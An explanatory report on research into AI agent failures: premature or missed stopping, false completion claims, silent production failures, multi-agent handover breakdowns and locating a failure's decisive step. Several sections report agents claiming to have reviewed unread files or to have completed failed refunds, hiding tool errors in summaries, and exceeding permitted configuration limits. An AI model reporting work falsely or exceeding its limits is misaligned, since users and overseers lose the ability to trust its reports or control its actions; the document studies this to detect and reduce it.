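A model can end a run by writing a message without a tool call or by calling a special "done" tool. The scaffold can also end the run at a set limit or when an outside check passes, such as a query confirming that a refund is on the right account. Developers have to write these outside checks for each task. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) found that many agent frameworks instead use the model's own signals to help decide when to stop.

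An agent can stop too early or too late. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7 Max was given a multi-stage research project. It wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for the next instruction, and ended the run after about 65 seconds without doing any experiments. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) tested agents that operate desktop programs for blind users. One agent created a new sheet in Excel but never signalled that it was done, so it kept pressing the button and adding sheets. Of 2,148 attempts that completed only part of the task, 19.1% involved stopping too early, repeating an action or continuing without progress.

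Models judge their own work unreliably, partly because they rely on the same beliefs that guided the work. If the refund agent had checked whether it had refunded the late order, it would have reviewed steps 4 to 6 and concluded that it had.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tested several ways of deciding whether a run may end. Liu took 36 small data tasks and planted eight kinds of fault in each, such as a missing part of the answer or data from the wrong date. A rule that relied on the agent's "done" signal accepted 252 of the 288 faulty endings, as did a rule that relied on the agent's self-check. A separate reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the whole trace and accepted only 56, but it also rejected 18 of 36 sound endings. Because Liu planted the faults, these figures show how well the stopping rules worked, not how often agents finish wrongly.

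The newest models may err towards caution. Wang, Wang and Wu had agents label the stage of the task in every message to a customer on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage in at most 12% of messages while work was under way, but in nearly 90% once it was finished. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were right in 74 to 100% of messages during the work, but in only 48 to 64% after completion, when their wrong labels all named an earlier stage. (Astra's figures ignore a formatting fault in its replies.)

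The meaning of "completed" in a model's report also depends on the model's situation. In a separate scripted test of nine models, the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was just as unfinished as before. The models may have been reporting that their own part was over, but a scaffold would treat that report as a signal to stop.

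### 310 diagnoses of IT incidents

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) examined these problems in IT work by applying the MAST taxonomy to 310 traces from ITBench, IBM's benchmark of IT tasks. The agent had to diagnose faults in applications running on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. It read alerts, logs and measurements, then named the components it thought were responsible.

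Sebin and colleagues measured recall, the share of the true causes that appear in the agent's answer. Wrong causes listed alongside the right ones don't lower recall, but each agent could name only three to five causes.

| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | Accepts a conclusion without verifying it |
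| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | Does not recognise when the task is complete |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | Loses the earlier history of the run |

Gemini-3-Flash often found the right signals but ended the run before checking its conclusion against the evidence. Kimi-K2 sometimes quit shortly before solving the problem and sometimes looped indefinitely. In 92% of its failed runs, it also took actions that did not match its reasoning. In about a quarter of its failed runs, it strayed from the incident, often because it began debugging its own scripts after a minor tool error.

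GPT-OSS-120B lost earlier context in 24% of its traces, compared with 7% for Kimi-K2 and none for Gemini-3-Flash. In long runs, it could lose track of the alerts it was supposed to explain. Sebin and colleagues describe its failures as a cascade in which one early mistake leads to many others. The average of 5.3 failure modes is consistent with a cascade, but a weak model could also make that many unrelated mistakes. The count does not show which mistake came first or whether one caused another.

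### Fatal and tolerated flaws

The study compares successful runs with failed ones. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, which is a failure mode in MAST. Repetition is often sensible in IT work, because an engineer may query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones. A company that counted flaws only in failed runs might therefore try to eliminate harmless repetition.

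Sebin and colleagues classify repetition as a flaw that agents can recover from, and five other flaws as fatal: stopping too early, failing to recognise the end of the task, losing the history, drifting off the task and not asking for clarification.

The paper is inconsistent about incorrect verification, in which the agent checks its work but reaches the wrong conclusion. It calls this flaw the strongest predictor of failure across all three models and describes a run with it as "likely dead", but its final list includes it among the recoverable flaws. The paper also treats a mismatch between reasoning and action as both fatal and recoverable.

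A flaw can strongly predict failure and still be recoverable. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75 of 100 runs, and incorrect verification occurs in 24 of the successes and 20 of the 25 failures. In this invented example, 45% of the runs with the flaw fail, compared with 9% of those without it. Most runs with the flaw still succeed, so it would be wrong to describe such a run as "likely dead".

The published figures are too vague to show whether ITBench resembles this example. Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs show a "52 percent increase" in incorrect verification over its successful ones. If 30% of the successful runs had the flaw, a relative increase would put the rate in failed runs at 46%, while an increase in percentage points would put it at 82%. An earlier version of the analysis, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) posted in December, called verification failures "near-universal", but a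 flaw that occurred in nearly every run could not predict which runs fail.

Even a precise difference would be only a correlation. Harder incidents probably cause both more flaws and more failures. Part of the link may also come from the definitions, since an agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and accepts it is counted as having verified incorrectly. Someone who knows that a run failed may also be quicker to decide that it stopped too early. To show that a flaw caused the failures, the researchers would have had to correct it and rerun the agent from that point.

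The post also omits who or what labelled the traces, how well the labellers agreed, and what level of recall counted as success. With a mean recall of 12.4%, GPT-OSS-120B probably had few successes to compare. The finding about repetition is fairly safe because it depends only on a count of successful runs, but the list of fatal flaws is better read as a set of hypotheses.

### Newer models on IT incidents

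Diagnosis remains difficult for newer models. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives an answer zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, the score is the share of named causes that are correct. The best model scored 47% in May 2026. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first, at 56.2%. This measure is stricter than recall, so these scores are not comparable with Gemini-3-Flash's 75.5%.

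Longer investigations did not produce better answers. In the May results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that investigated for too long tended to list side effects of the fault as causes. This compares different models, so it doesn't prove that Gemini would have done better by stopping sooner.

Repairs are a harder test of when to stop, because a service can look healthy before it has recovered. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on repairing 20 broken systems, with an hour for each attempt. After the agent said it was finished, a program monitored the service under continuing traffic for three minutes. The program also restarted the affected part or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair held. The table shows five of the models. Its last three columns are shares of each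 model's failures, and other kinds of failure make up the rest.

| Model | Runs passed | Never declared completion | Declared too early | Repair did not last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 31.8% | 26.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 13.4% | 32.4% | 24.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 5.3% | 33.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 26.9% | 25.1% | 25.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 31.9% |

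Small differences in this table mean little. The pass rates imply 1,861 failures across all ten models, but the failure analysis counts 1,948.

Agents had repaired the system in only eight of the 325 runs where they never declared the task complete. A longer time limit might have helped in some of the other runs, but better judgment about when to stop would not have.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is knowing when to stop. They base this on 1,638 runs in which the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, only 59% of which passed. In 340 of the 672 that failed, the only problem was that the service had not recovered. Another 329 failed a safety check, most often because the agent had moved scheduled maintenance to a time that was still unsafe. Some agents also fixed a setting and then raised it past its permitted limit.

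Some agents stopped before the service had recovered, while others spoiled a good repair by making more changes. Waiting alone would not have solved the problem for the agents that stopped early, because most of the unrecovered services stayed unhealthy throughout the three minutes of grading. The original fault had often left duplicate records or a backlog of requests that the agent still had to clear.

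Agents that declared completion within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% of those that took ten minutes or more. Agents that stopped sooner also did better within the same task, so task difficulty does not explain the whole gap. But an agent that sees something is still wrong will take longer, so stopping sooner would not necessarily raise its chances of passing. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, a gain that could be chance, while the cost rose 2.3 times.

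An agent can test its work and still wrongly report success, because a single successful test may not be enough evidence. In an extra experiment, Fu and colleagues modified one task so that a hidden process reintroduced the database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had first tested the database, and the test had succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned.

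### Claims of completed work

An agent makes a false completion report, the reverse of a corrupt success, when it tells the user that unfinished or incorrect work is done.

Newer models often make false reports of success when they review files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five jobs, such as turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files fitted within each model's context limit, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. The researchers used the tool calls to check which files the agent had read. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

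| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those they either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unread files. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

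Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58%, and agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Users of the agents that admitted a gap at least knew that someone had to finish the review.

These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday office work. Smyth and colleagues developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they used large, demanding collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. The tool calls show which files an agent never opened, so we can be much more confident that the behaviour occurs than about how often it does.

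Training may partly explain why agents report work they did not do. A grader that sees only the final report may reward an agent for claiming to have finished and penalise one that admits a gap. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported, so it never learned to distinguish doing the work from reporting it. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its older model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that it later rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

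*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight models on τ²-bench. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and about 47% of the failed retail runs, for example by confirming a refund that did not exist. Across all domains, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose long reasoning often justified the claim instead of checking it. Some of these claims may have been true, because a correct run is still marked as failed if the task's answer key is wrong, as it was for several of the original airline tasks.

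Only 3% of the failed telecom runs ended in a false claim. The simulated customer in these runs can check the phone's condition, which makes a false claim easier to expose. Advani suggests that this independent check deters false claims, but telecom also differs from the other domains in many ways.

LLM judges were poor at detecting false claims of success. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones, and the best had an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to label runs as successful when the closing message was confident. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored about 0.83. When each method flagged 10% of the runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were wrong, and it did worse when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs,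 or the reverse. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

Agents report failures more honestly when the failure is in plain view. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on requests where a tool call had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed an unsupported success in 34% of its replies and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25%. But for these two models and Nemotron Super 3, false claims were close to zero when the request was neutral or urgent, and reached 85% when the prompt forced a choice between answers. They were also common when the prompt pressed the agent to conceal the failure. An error message alone is therefore unlikely to lead these models to make a false report, but user pressure might.

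### Silent failures in one production system

In a deployed system, the model may never learn that a tool failed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its user by chat. In each incident, something was wrong but the automated indicators stayed green.

One nightly job used a language model to look for common themes in the user's notes. A malformed character from a web page broke a request to the model, and the service returned an error. A logging function then wrote the error message to the same output that the program read as data, so the message became part of the input to the next step, in which the model had to find connections between the notes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist, and the system sent it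 to the user as a routine digest. Sending log messages to a separate output would have prevented this.

The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days before anyone noticed or understood them. In the 13-hour case, an agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file whose name had a special meaning in the system. The note switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a fixed code. The system removed that code before delivery, so the user received no replies. In the 60-day case, the operating system blocked backups to an external drive. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, whose empty output looked normal.

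The user discovered about 70% of the failures by noticing problems with the system's output, such as a digest that seemed shallow or did not arrive. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them. The checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of them from recurring.

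Only four of the 22 incidents involved invented content, and in one of those a script produced it after a model call failed. The 60-day failure did not depend on a language model either. Most of the silent failures therefore came from familiar software faults, although a fluent invented report is harder to spot than a missing one.

The study covers one system with one operator, who also wrote the study and classified the incidents with help from Claude. The 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive user. The automated tests look less effective than they are because the faults they caught never became silent incidents. The study also omits failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended, so some failures may have lasted longer than 60 days.

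## What else fails when several agents share the work?

Companies rarely give one employee access to every system, and some restrict agents in the same way. One agent might answer customers while another makes payments, each with its own tools, permissions and instructions. The split limits the damage any one agent can do. It also keeps irrelevant material out of each agent's prompt and lets agents work in parallel or run on different models.

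Sharing work among agents requires a handover whenever one agent passes work to another. Suppose a support agent reads Maria Lopez's email and a separate payment agent makes the refund. The support agent has to select the facts that the payment agent needs and send them at the right time, and the payment agent has to understand them and act. If the support agent sends only an instruction to refund $12 to Maria Lopez, the payment agent must choose between accounts 1041 and 2087 without the email address that tells them apart. If the support agent wrongly names account 2087, the payment agent has no reason to doubt the account number. But if the support agent also includes the email address, the payment agent can compare it with the account and catch the mistake.

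### A simulated company with 11 agents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, tested such handovers with EntCollabBench, a benchmark that simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. Eight agents handle operations such as IT incidents, personnel cases and code changes, and the other three approve or reject requests on financial, legal or procurement grounds. Each agent has its own memory and login credentials. The servers reject its calls to systems outside its job, so it has to message another agent when a task needs those systems. All 300 tasks involve at least two departments.

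Three language models graded each role by majority vote, comparing its actions with a reference solution and with the changes in the databases. Their verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts in 97 of 100 cases. A task passes only if every role in it passes. Some tasks have several stages. Each stage starts with a new instruction to a different agent and depends on the stage before. The table shows seven of the 12 models.

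| Model | All tasks | Workflow, one stage | Workflow, several stages | Approval, one stage | Approval, several stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0% | 61.3% | 50.0% | 78.8% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.3% | 52.5% | 45.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 78.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 41.9% | 45.0% | 63.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.3% | 40.6% | 5.0% | 67.5% | 30.0% |
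| Qwen3.5-122B | 33.3% | 30.6% | 15.0% | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 5.0% |

Agents passed single roles much more often than whole tasks. On the one-stage tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 88% of its roles but only 67% of the tasks. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is routing work and passing on context, not tool use.

Failures compound over roles just as they do over steps, so the gap alone does not support that conclusion. The role-by-role results imply that a one-stage workflow task involved four roles on average, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 88.6% of them. If roles failed independently, all four would pass in about 62% of tasks (0.886^4), and the actual figure was 61%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same calculation gives 53%, and the actual figure was 52.5%. The role scores also already include some handover errors, since an agent fails its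 own role if it forgets to pass the work on.

The agent that maintains the company's knowledge articles provides better evidence. It passed 64% of the time when it started the task itself, but only 46% when another agent started the task and had to hand it over. In those cases, the earlier agent had often sent incomplete instructions or none. The two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty, so handovers might not explain the whole gap.

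In the three-stage workflow tasks, 77.3% of runs passed the first stage, 61.4% passed the first two, and 24.5% passed all three. Only 40% of the runs that passed the first two stages also passed the last, which often required an email, a calendar entry and one more handover. GPT-5.4 completed just two of the 40 multi-stage workflow tasks, in large part because its collaboration agent, which handles email and calendars, passed only about a third of its 31 attempts.

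### Missing files, wrong parameters and actions that never happened

Yu and colleagues describe agent failures through example traces and give no counts, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

Some agents never handed the work over. In one run, Qwen3.5-122B sent an email and created a meeting as instructed, then tried to update a knowledge article itself, even though it lacked the tool for that and a colleague had it. The tasks that Yu et al. print usually name the colleague to contact, so in such cases the agent ignored an instruction rather than misjudging whose job it was.

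Other agents handed over work without the material it required. One agent asked a colleague to write a knowledge article but did not send the text. When the colleague asked for it, the first agent ended the run without replying. In another run, an agent was supposed to fill a file with database code from a shared drive, but it never fetched the code. It put a placeholder comment in the file and passed the work on.

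Timing also caused failures. A developer agent asked a tester to edit a file on a branch (a separate copy of the code) that did not exist yet. The tester failed, the developer then created the branch, and nobody repeated the request. The developer had sent the right request to the right colleague, so the mistake is visible only in the order of events.

Many runs failed because the agent chose the right tool but filled in the wrong values. An agent asked to create a software incident left out the category, and the system filed the incident as a general inquiry without returning an error. Another agent had to link an article to an incident as the applied solution, but it used the parameter name "link_type" instead of "used_as". The system again returned no error and recorded the article as merely suggested.

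One such mistake spread through a whole team. The task was to update incident INC_051. One agent searched for that identifier with a tool that expected a different kind of number, found nothing, and concluded that the incident did not exist. It then created a new one, INC_101. The other agents linked the article, updated a personnel case and sent emails as planned, but the original incident was never updated. A single agent could also have confused the identifiers, but in a team, the agents that continue the work may never see the failed search that would have revealed the mistake.

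An instruction can also leave out a detail that the agent has to find for itself. GPT-5.4 had to add a meeting to "Alice's primary calendar" and understandably guessed that the calendar's identifier was her email address. The correct identifier was "alice-primary", which does not appear in the instruction. The tool returned an error because no such calendar existed, but GPT-5.4 ignored the error, moved on to the next handover and left the missing meeting out of its final summary.

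In other runs, the agent never carried out the intended action. MiniMax-M2.7 made a valid handover in the first stage of an approval task, but in the second stage it wrote what looked like a tool call as ordinary text, so the scaffold had nothing to run. Qwen3.5-9B often listed the available tools, read their descriptions and stopped. A written-out call can look like a completed one to anyone who reads only the messages, so a reviewer has to check that the trace contains a matching result.

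An agent that hands over a case may not see how many tokens the next agent uses before failing. In one approval task, an agent running on MiMo-V2-Flash correctly sent a case to the legal specialist. The specialist read one policy file 500 times and used 104 million input tokens before it exceeded its context limit. The first agent, which had used about 336,000 tokens, received only an error message.

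### 881 traces from industrial maintenance

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied a smaller team of agents that answers questions about cooling equipment in data centres. A supervisor agent consults four specialists, which cover sensor readings, known equipment faults, forecasts and maintenance orders. Of the benchmark's 141 tasks, 99 need only one specialist.

The researchers collected 881 traces from seven models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and the small Granite 3.3 8B. GPT-4.1 then labelled the failures in the traces using MAST's 14 failure modes. Many were specification issues, which newer versions of MAST call system design issues.

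For each trace, the prompt also allowed GPT-4.1 to describe up to two failures that MAST does not cover. It did so for 349 traces, or about 40%, and Patel and colleagues grouped the resulting 513 descriptions by similarity of meaning.

| Failure outside MAST | Descriptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does not recover effectively from an error | 160 | 31.2% |
| Overstates what it has completed | 122 | 23.8% |
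| Gives confusing or superfluous output | 110 | 21.4% |
| Does not handle a tool failure | 53 | 10.3% |
| Does not act on feedback | 41 | 8.0% |
| Writes an action in an invalid format | 27 | 5.3% |

The shares are percentages of the 513 descriptions, so 31.2% does not mean that nearly a third of all traces had a recovery problem. The 40% is probably too high, because the prompt invited the model to look for new failures, and some of those it found are not very new. For example, an agent that does not act on a colleague's feedback also fits MAST's "ignores another agent's input". GPT-4.1 was also an imperfect judge. When Patel and colleagues compared models with human experts on a different task, grading the answers, GPT-4.1's kappa was only 0.44, and they chose Llama 4 Maverick for the grading.

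The two largest groups of failures on the list, poor recovery and false reports of completion, are also common in agents that work alone. Only the feedback group clearly depends on having a team.

The supervisor also relied heavily on worked examples in its prompt, which showed requests to each specialist and the replies. When Patel and colleagues removed the examples, GPT-4.1 completed 22 of 65 tasks instead of 52, and Granite completed 2 instead of 40. Adding ten irrelevant agents to the team, such as one that answered questions about company holidays, slightly improved the scores. These models are old, and newer ones may need fewer examples.

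### Which messages break down?

Agents rarely withhold information or ignore each other, at least by MAST's count. In the latest version of their paper, which covers 1,642 traces, Cemri and colleagues classify 0.85% of all failures as withheld information and 1.9% as ignored input. In one trace, an agent in charge of a phone app had the required username format but did not pass it to its supervisor. The supervisor did not ask for it, and its logins failed repeatedly. The most common failure in the category called inter-agent misalignment is a mismatch between reasoning and action, at 13.2%, which can also occur in an agent working alone.

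Pitre and colleagues reported much higher percentages than MAST in their collection of failed debates between models. Agents failed to correct an error in 94.9% of these debates, and the group handled agreement badly in 83.4%, for example by settling on an answer too soon. These percentages are shares of debates, each of which can have several labels, while MAST's are shares of all failures. The 94.9% is also high partly by definition, because agents in a debate that ends with a wrong answer have usually failed to correct an error.

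Agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Coordination problems appeared in 53% and 14%, respectively. Misuse of tools or evidence was about equally common in both, at 38% and 39%.

Things often went wrong in the second round, because that is when agents first see each other's answers. Individual reasoning errors became less frequent and errors of agreement more frequent. Groups that agreed too early were also more likely to ignore a tool result afterwards. An agent that reviews a refund after reading a colleague's approval may be in the same position, and might do better if it checked the records before reading the approval.

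Discussion still helped more often than it hurt. By the published figures, the first majority was wrong in about 61% of debates, and a third of those groups ended with the right answer. Groups that began with a correct majority lost it about 9% of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from a second attempt at the question rather than from the discussion. The benefit also depended on the subject. On ethics questions, discussion turned a correct majority into a wrong answer in 12% of debates and a wrong majority into a correct answer in 3%. Agents who were right but outnumbered lost the argument more than twice as often as they won it.

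Pitre and colleagues used open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and their debates involved no permissions or shared business records. Their results apply most directly to teams that review or vote on an answer. They apply less directly to teams like those in EntCollabBench, where an agent may never receive the file it needs.

### Does the pattern of connections matter?

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the failures of teams with different communication patterns in 851 MAST traces. The table lists the failures that were unusually common in each pattern. It uses MAST's names for them because Liu and colleagues describe some of them differently.

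| Pattern | How information moves | Unusually common failures |
|---|---|---|
| Layered | Each agent passes its work to the next | Withholding information; ignoring another agent's input |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns work and collects results | Stopping too early; missing or incorrect verification |
| Shared message pool | All agents read and add to a common record | Not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; acting against one's own reasoning |

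The results make sense because in a chain, a fact that one agent omits never reaches the later agents, while in a shared pool, every agent can see the facts but may misread what they refer to. The association is very unlikely to be chance (p is about 10^-70), although the test overstates the certainty because it counts several failures in one trace as separate observations.

More seriously, each pattern in the MAST traces comes with particular software and often with particular tasks, which could themselves cause the differences. To address this, Liu and colleagues used a single framework to generate 408 more traces covering all the patterns, including one where agents work as equals with no coordinator. They report broadly consistent failure profiles in these traces.

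Telling an LLM judge the pattern also helps it label failures. Liu and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages performance over the 14 failure modes and penalises both missed failures and false alarms. Describing the pattern and its typical failures raised a small GPT model's score from 0.173 to 0.350, but GPT-5.4's only from 0.372 to 0.399. The description included how often each failure had occurred with that pattern in earlier traces, so the small model's gain may come from these frequencies rather than from the information about the team's structure. The best score was still only 0.399 out of 1, so these automatic labels are poor.

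It is less clear whether the pattern changes how often a team fails. Pitre and colleagues found that adding a supervisor to a debate made the answers less erratic but did not reduce failures overall. Neither assigning explicit roles nor increasing the team from three agents to seven had a detectable effect. Letting agents search for evidence had a much larger effect. On questions that combine several facts, it cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

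In AssetOpsBench, however, results depended heavily on how the agents shared the work. GPT-4.1 completed 65% of tasks when the supervisor chose each request after seeing the previous reply, but scored only 38 to 44% on most measures when the supervisor planned all the requests in advance. A plan made in advance cannot account for an unexpected reply, such as a sensor record showing that a machine was switched off.

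### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues argued in 2025 that better models alone would not remove these failures. They compared teams of agents to organisations, which can fail badly even with capable staff if their structure is flawed. Their evidence included the redesigned system mentioned earlier, whose success rate rose by up to 15.6% with the same model. They also questioned whether teams were worth using, citing earlier work in which teams often did little better than a single agent, or than taking the best of several attempts.

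Results from 2026 show that the model matters more than this argument implies. In EntCollabBench, the organisation stays the same and only the model changes, and success ranges from 7.7% to 62.0%. Failures also become simpler with better models. In the IT incidents described earlier, Gemini-3-Flash had about half as many failure modes per failed run as GPT-OSS-120B, and Sebin and colleagues argue that isolated failures are easier to fix through engineering. If so, good design would still be needed with better models, and it would be more effective.

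A stronger model does not always work better with other agents, however. Qwen3.5-122B completed more individual stages of the multi-stage workflow tasks than the smaller Qwen3.5-35B (68 versus 63 out of 120), but fewer whole tasks (6 versus 9 out of 40). The three-task difference could be chance, but GPT-5.4's drop from 40.6% on one-stage workflow tasks to 5.0% on multi-stage ones is harder to explain that way.

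The prediction has held so far in a limited sense, since even the best model in EntCollabBench failed 38% of the tasks. But the test dates from May 2026 and does not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. A model that always sent the right file and checked every error message would eliminate most of the failures in the example traces without any change to the organisation. Other failures would remain. For example, no model can make the comparison if the payment agent's request form has no field for an email address and its permissions do not let it look one up.

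The case for single agents also needs newer evidence. EntCollabBench compares models within one organisation, so it does not test how a single agent with every permission would do on the same tasks. It does show that teamwork can use a lot of tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 8.9 million tokens on one successful three-stage task, 6.8 million of them in the customer support agent, which kept consulting other agents and rechecking finished work.

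A company that uses a team of agents to get better answers can run a single agent on the same tasks and see whether the team's results justify the extra cost. But if the company uses separate agents so that the one reading customers' emails can't make payments, a single agent with every permission would remove that separation, even if it completed more tasks.

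## How is the step where a failure began located?

A developer repairing an agent needs to find the step where a run went wrong, which is often earlier than the step where the damage appears. In the refund run, a developer who noticed only the wrong payment at step 6 might rewrite the payment instructions, but the agent would still pick the wrong Maria Lopez at step 3. Failure attribution means identifying the step that caused a failure and, where several agents share the work, the agent responsible.

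### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that much later work starts from. They imagine replacing the agent's action at step t with a correct one. The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later steps follow correctly from the change. If this turns the failed run into a success, step t contains a decisive error. A run can have several such errors, so the decisive step is the earliest one. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one:

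t* = min { t : Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0 }

In the refund run, the correct action at step 3 was to compare the email addresses and open record 1041. The agent would then have found the late order on that account and refunded the right customer. Refunding account 1041 at step 6 would also have led to the correct refund, but step 3 is the decisive step because it comes earlier. Correcting the message at step 8 would not have helped, because the money would already have gone to account 2087.

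The definition assumes that someone has already decided which steps are mistakes. If the agent had searched by email address at step 2, it would have received only record 1041, and the run would probably have succeeded. But searching by name is a reasonable start as long as the agent compares the addresses afterwards, so step 2 doesn't have to count as a mistake.

Other researchers define this step differently. Barke and colleagues, for example, label the first failure that the agent doesn't recover from. In one trace, Zhang and colleagues had marked an earlier mistake, but the lead agent got past it by switching from a web agent to a file agent. Barke and colleagues therefore chose a later step, where the lead agent invented a file path.

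*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) locates a failure at the earliest point where it becomes inevitable. If a later agent is responsible for catching a mistake and misses it, the paper attributes the failure to that agent. If a separate payment agent had to check the email address before paying, this definition would mark the payment at step 6, while the formula above would still give step 3. A method designed for one definition can therefore lose points on a dataset that uses another.

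### Scoring an answer

Researchers compare a method's answers with labels from human annotators, or with the positions of faults they planted themselves. Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the method names the right agent. Step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. Accuracy within a tolerance of δ steps also counts near misses:

|predicted step − labelled step| ≤ δ

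A method that answers "step 6" for the refund run gets no credit for step accuracy, but full credit if answers can be off by up to three steps. That tolerance accepts any answer from step 1 to step 6, which is most of the run, so the more lenient score is not very informative on short traces. Agent accuracy is not informative here either, because the run has only one agent. In larger teams, a method that always names the busiest agent can get a misleadingly high score for agent accuracy, which is one reason *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) left that measure out of its tests.

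### Three ways to search a trace

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs by teams of agents in a dataset called Who&When. Most come from teams that software assembled for each task, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using an LLM judge to identify the same agent and step.

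The simplest method is to judge the whole trace at once. For the refund, the judge reads all eight steps and names the one where the failure began. It can see that the money reached an account with a different email address and work back to step 3, but it has to find that step among everything else in the trace.

In step-by-step judging, the judge reads the trace from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. It should accept steps 1 and 2 and stop at step 3, without seeing the refund. If it wrongly objects to the search by name at step 2, it stops there and identifies the wrong step.

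The judge can also halve the trace repeatedly. In an eight-step trace, it decides whether the mistake lies in steps 1 to 4 or 5 to 8, then in steps 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, and finally in step 3 or step 4. This takes three questions, and a 128-step trace takes seven. But a judge that notices the payment at step 6 may choose steps 5 to 8 at the start, which rules out step 3 for the rest of the search.

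With GPT-4o as the judge, judging the whole trace at once was best at naming the right agent, with 53.5% accuracy, but it found the exact step in only about 9% of cases, which is worse than random guessing. Judging step by step was best at finding the step, with 14.2% accuracy, but it named the right agent in only 32% of cases. Zhang and colleagues explain that naming the agent requires an overview of the run, while finding the step requires picking out one detail from a long text, which models struggle to do.

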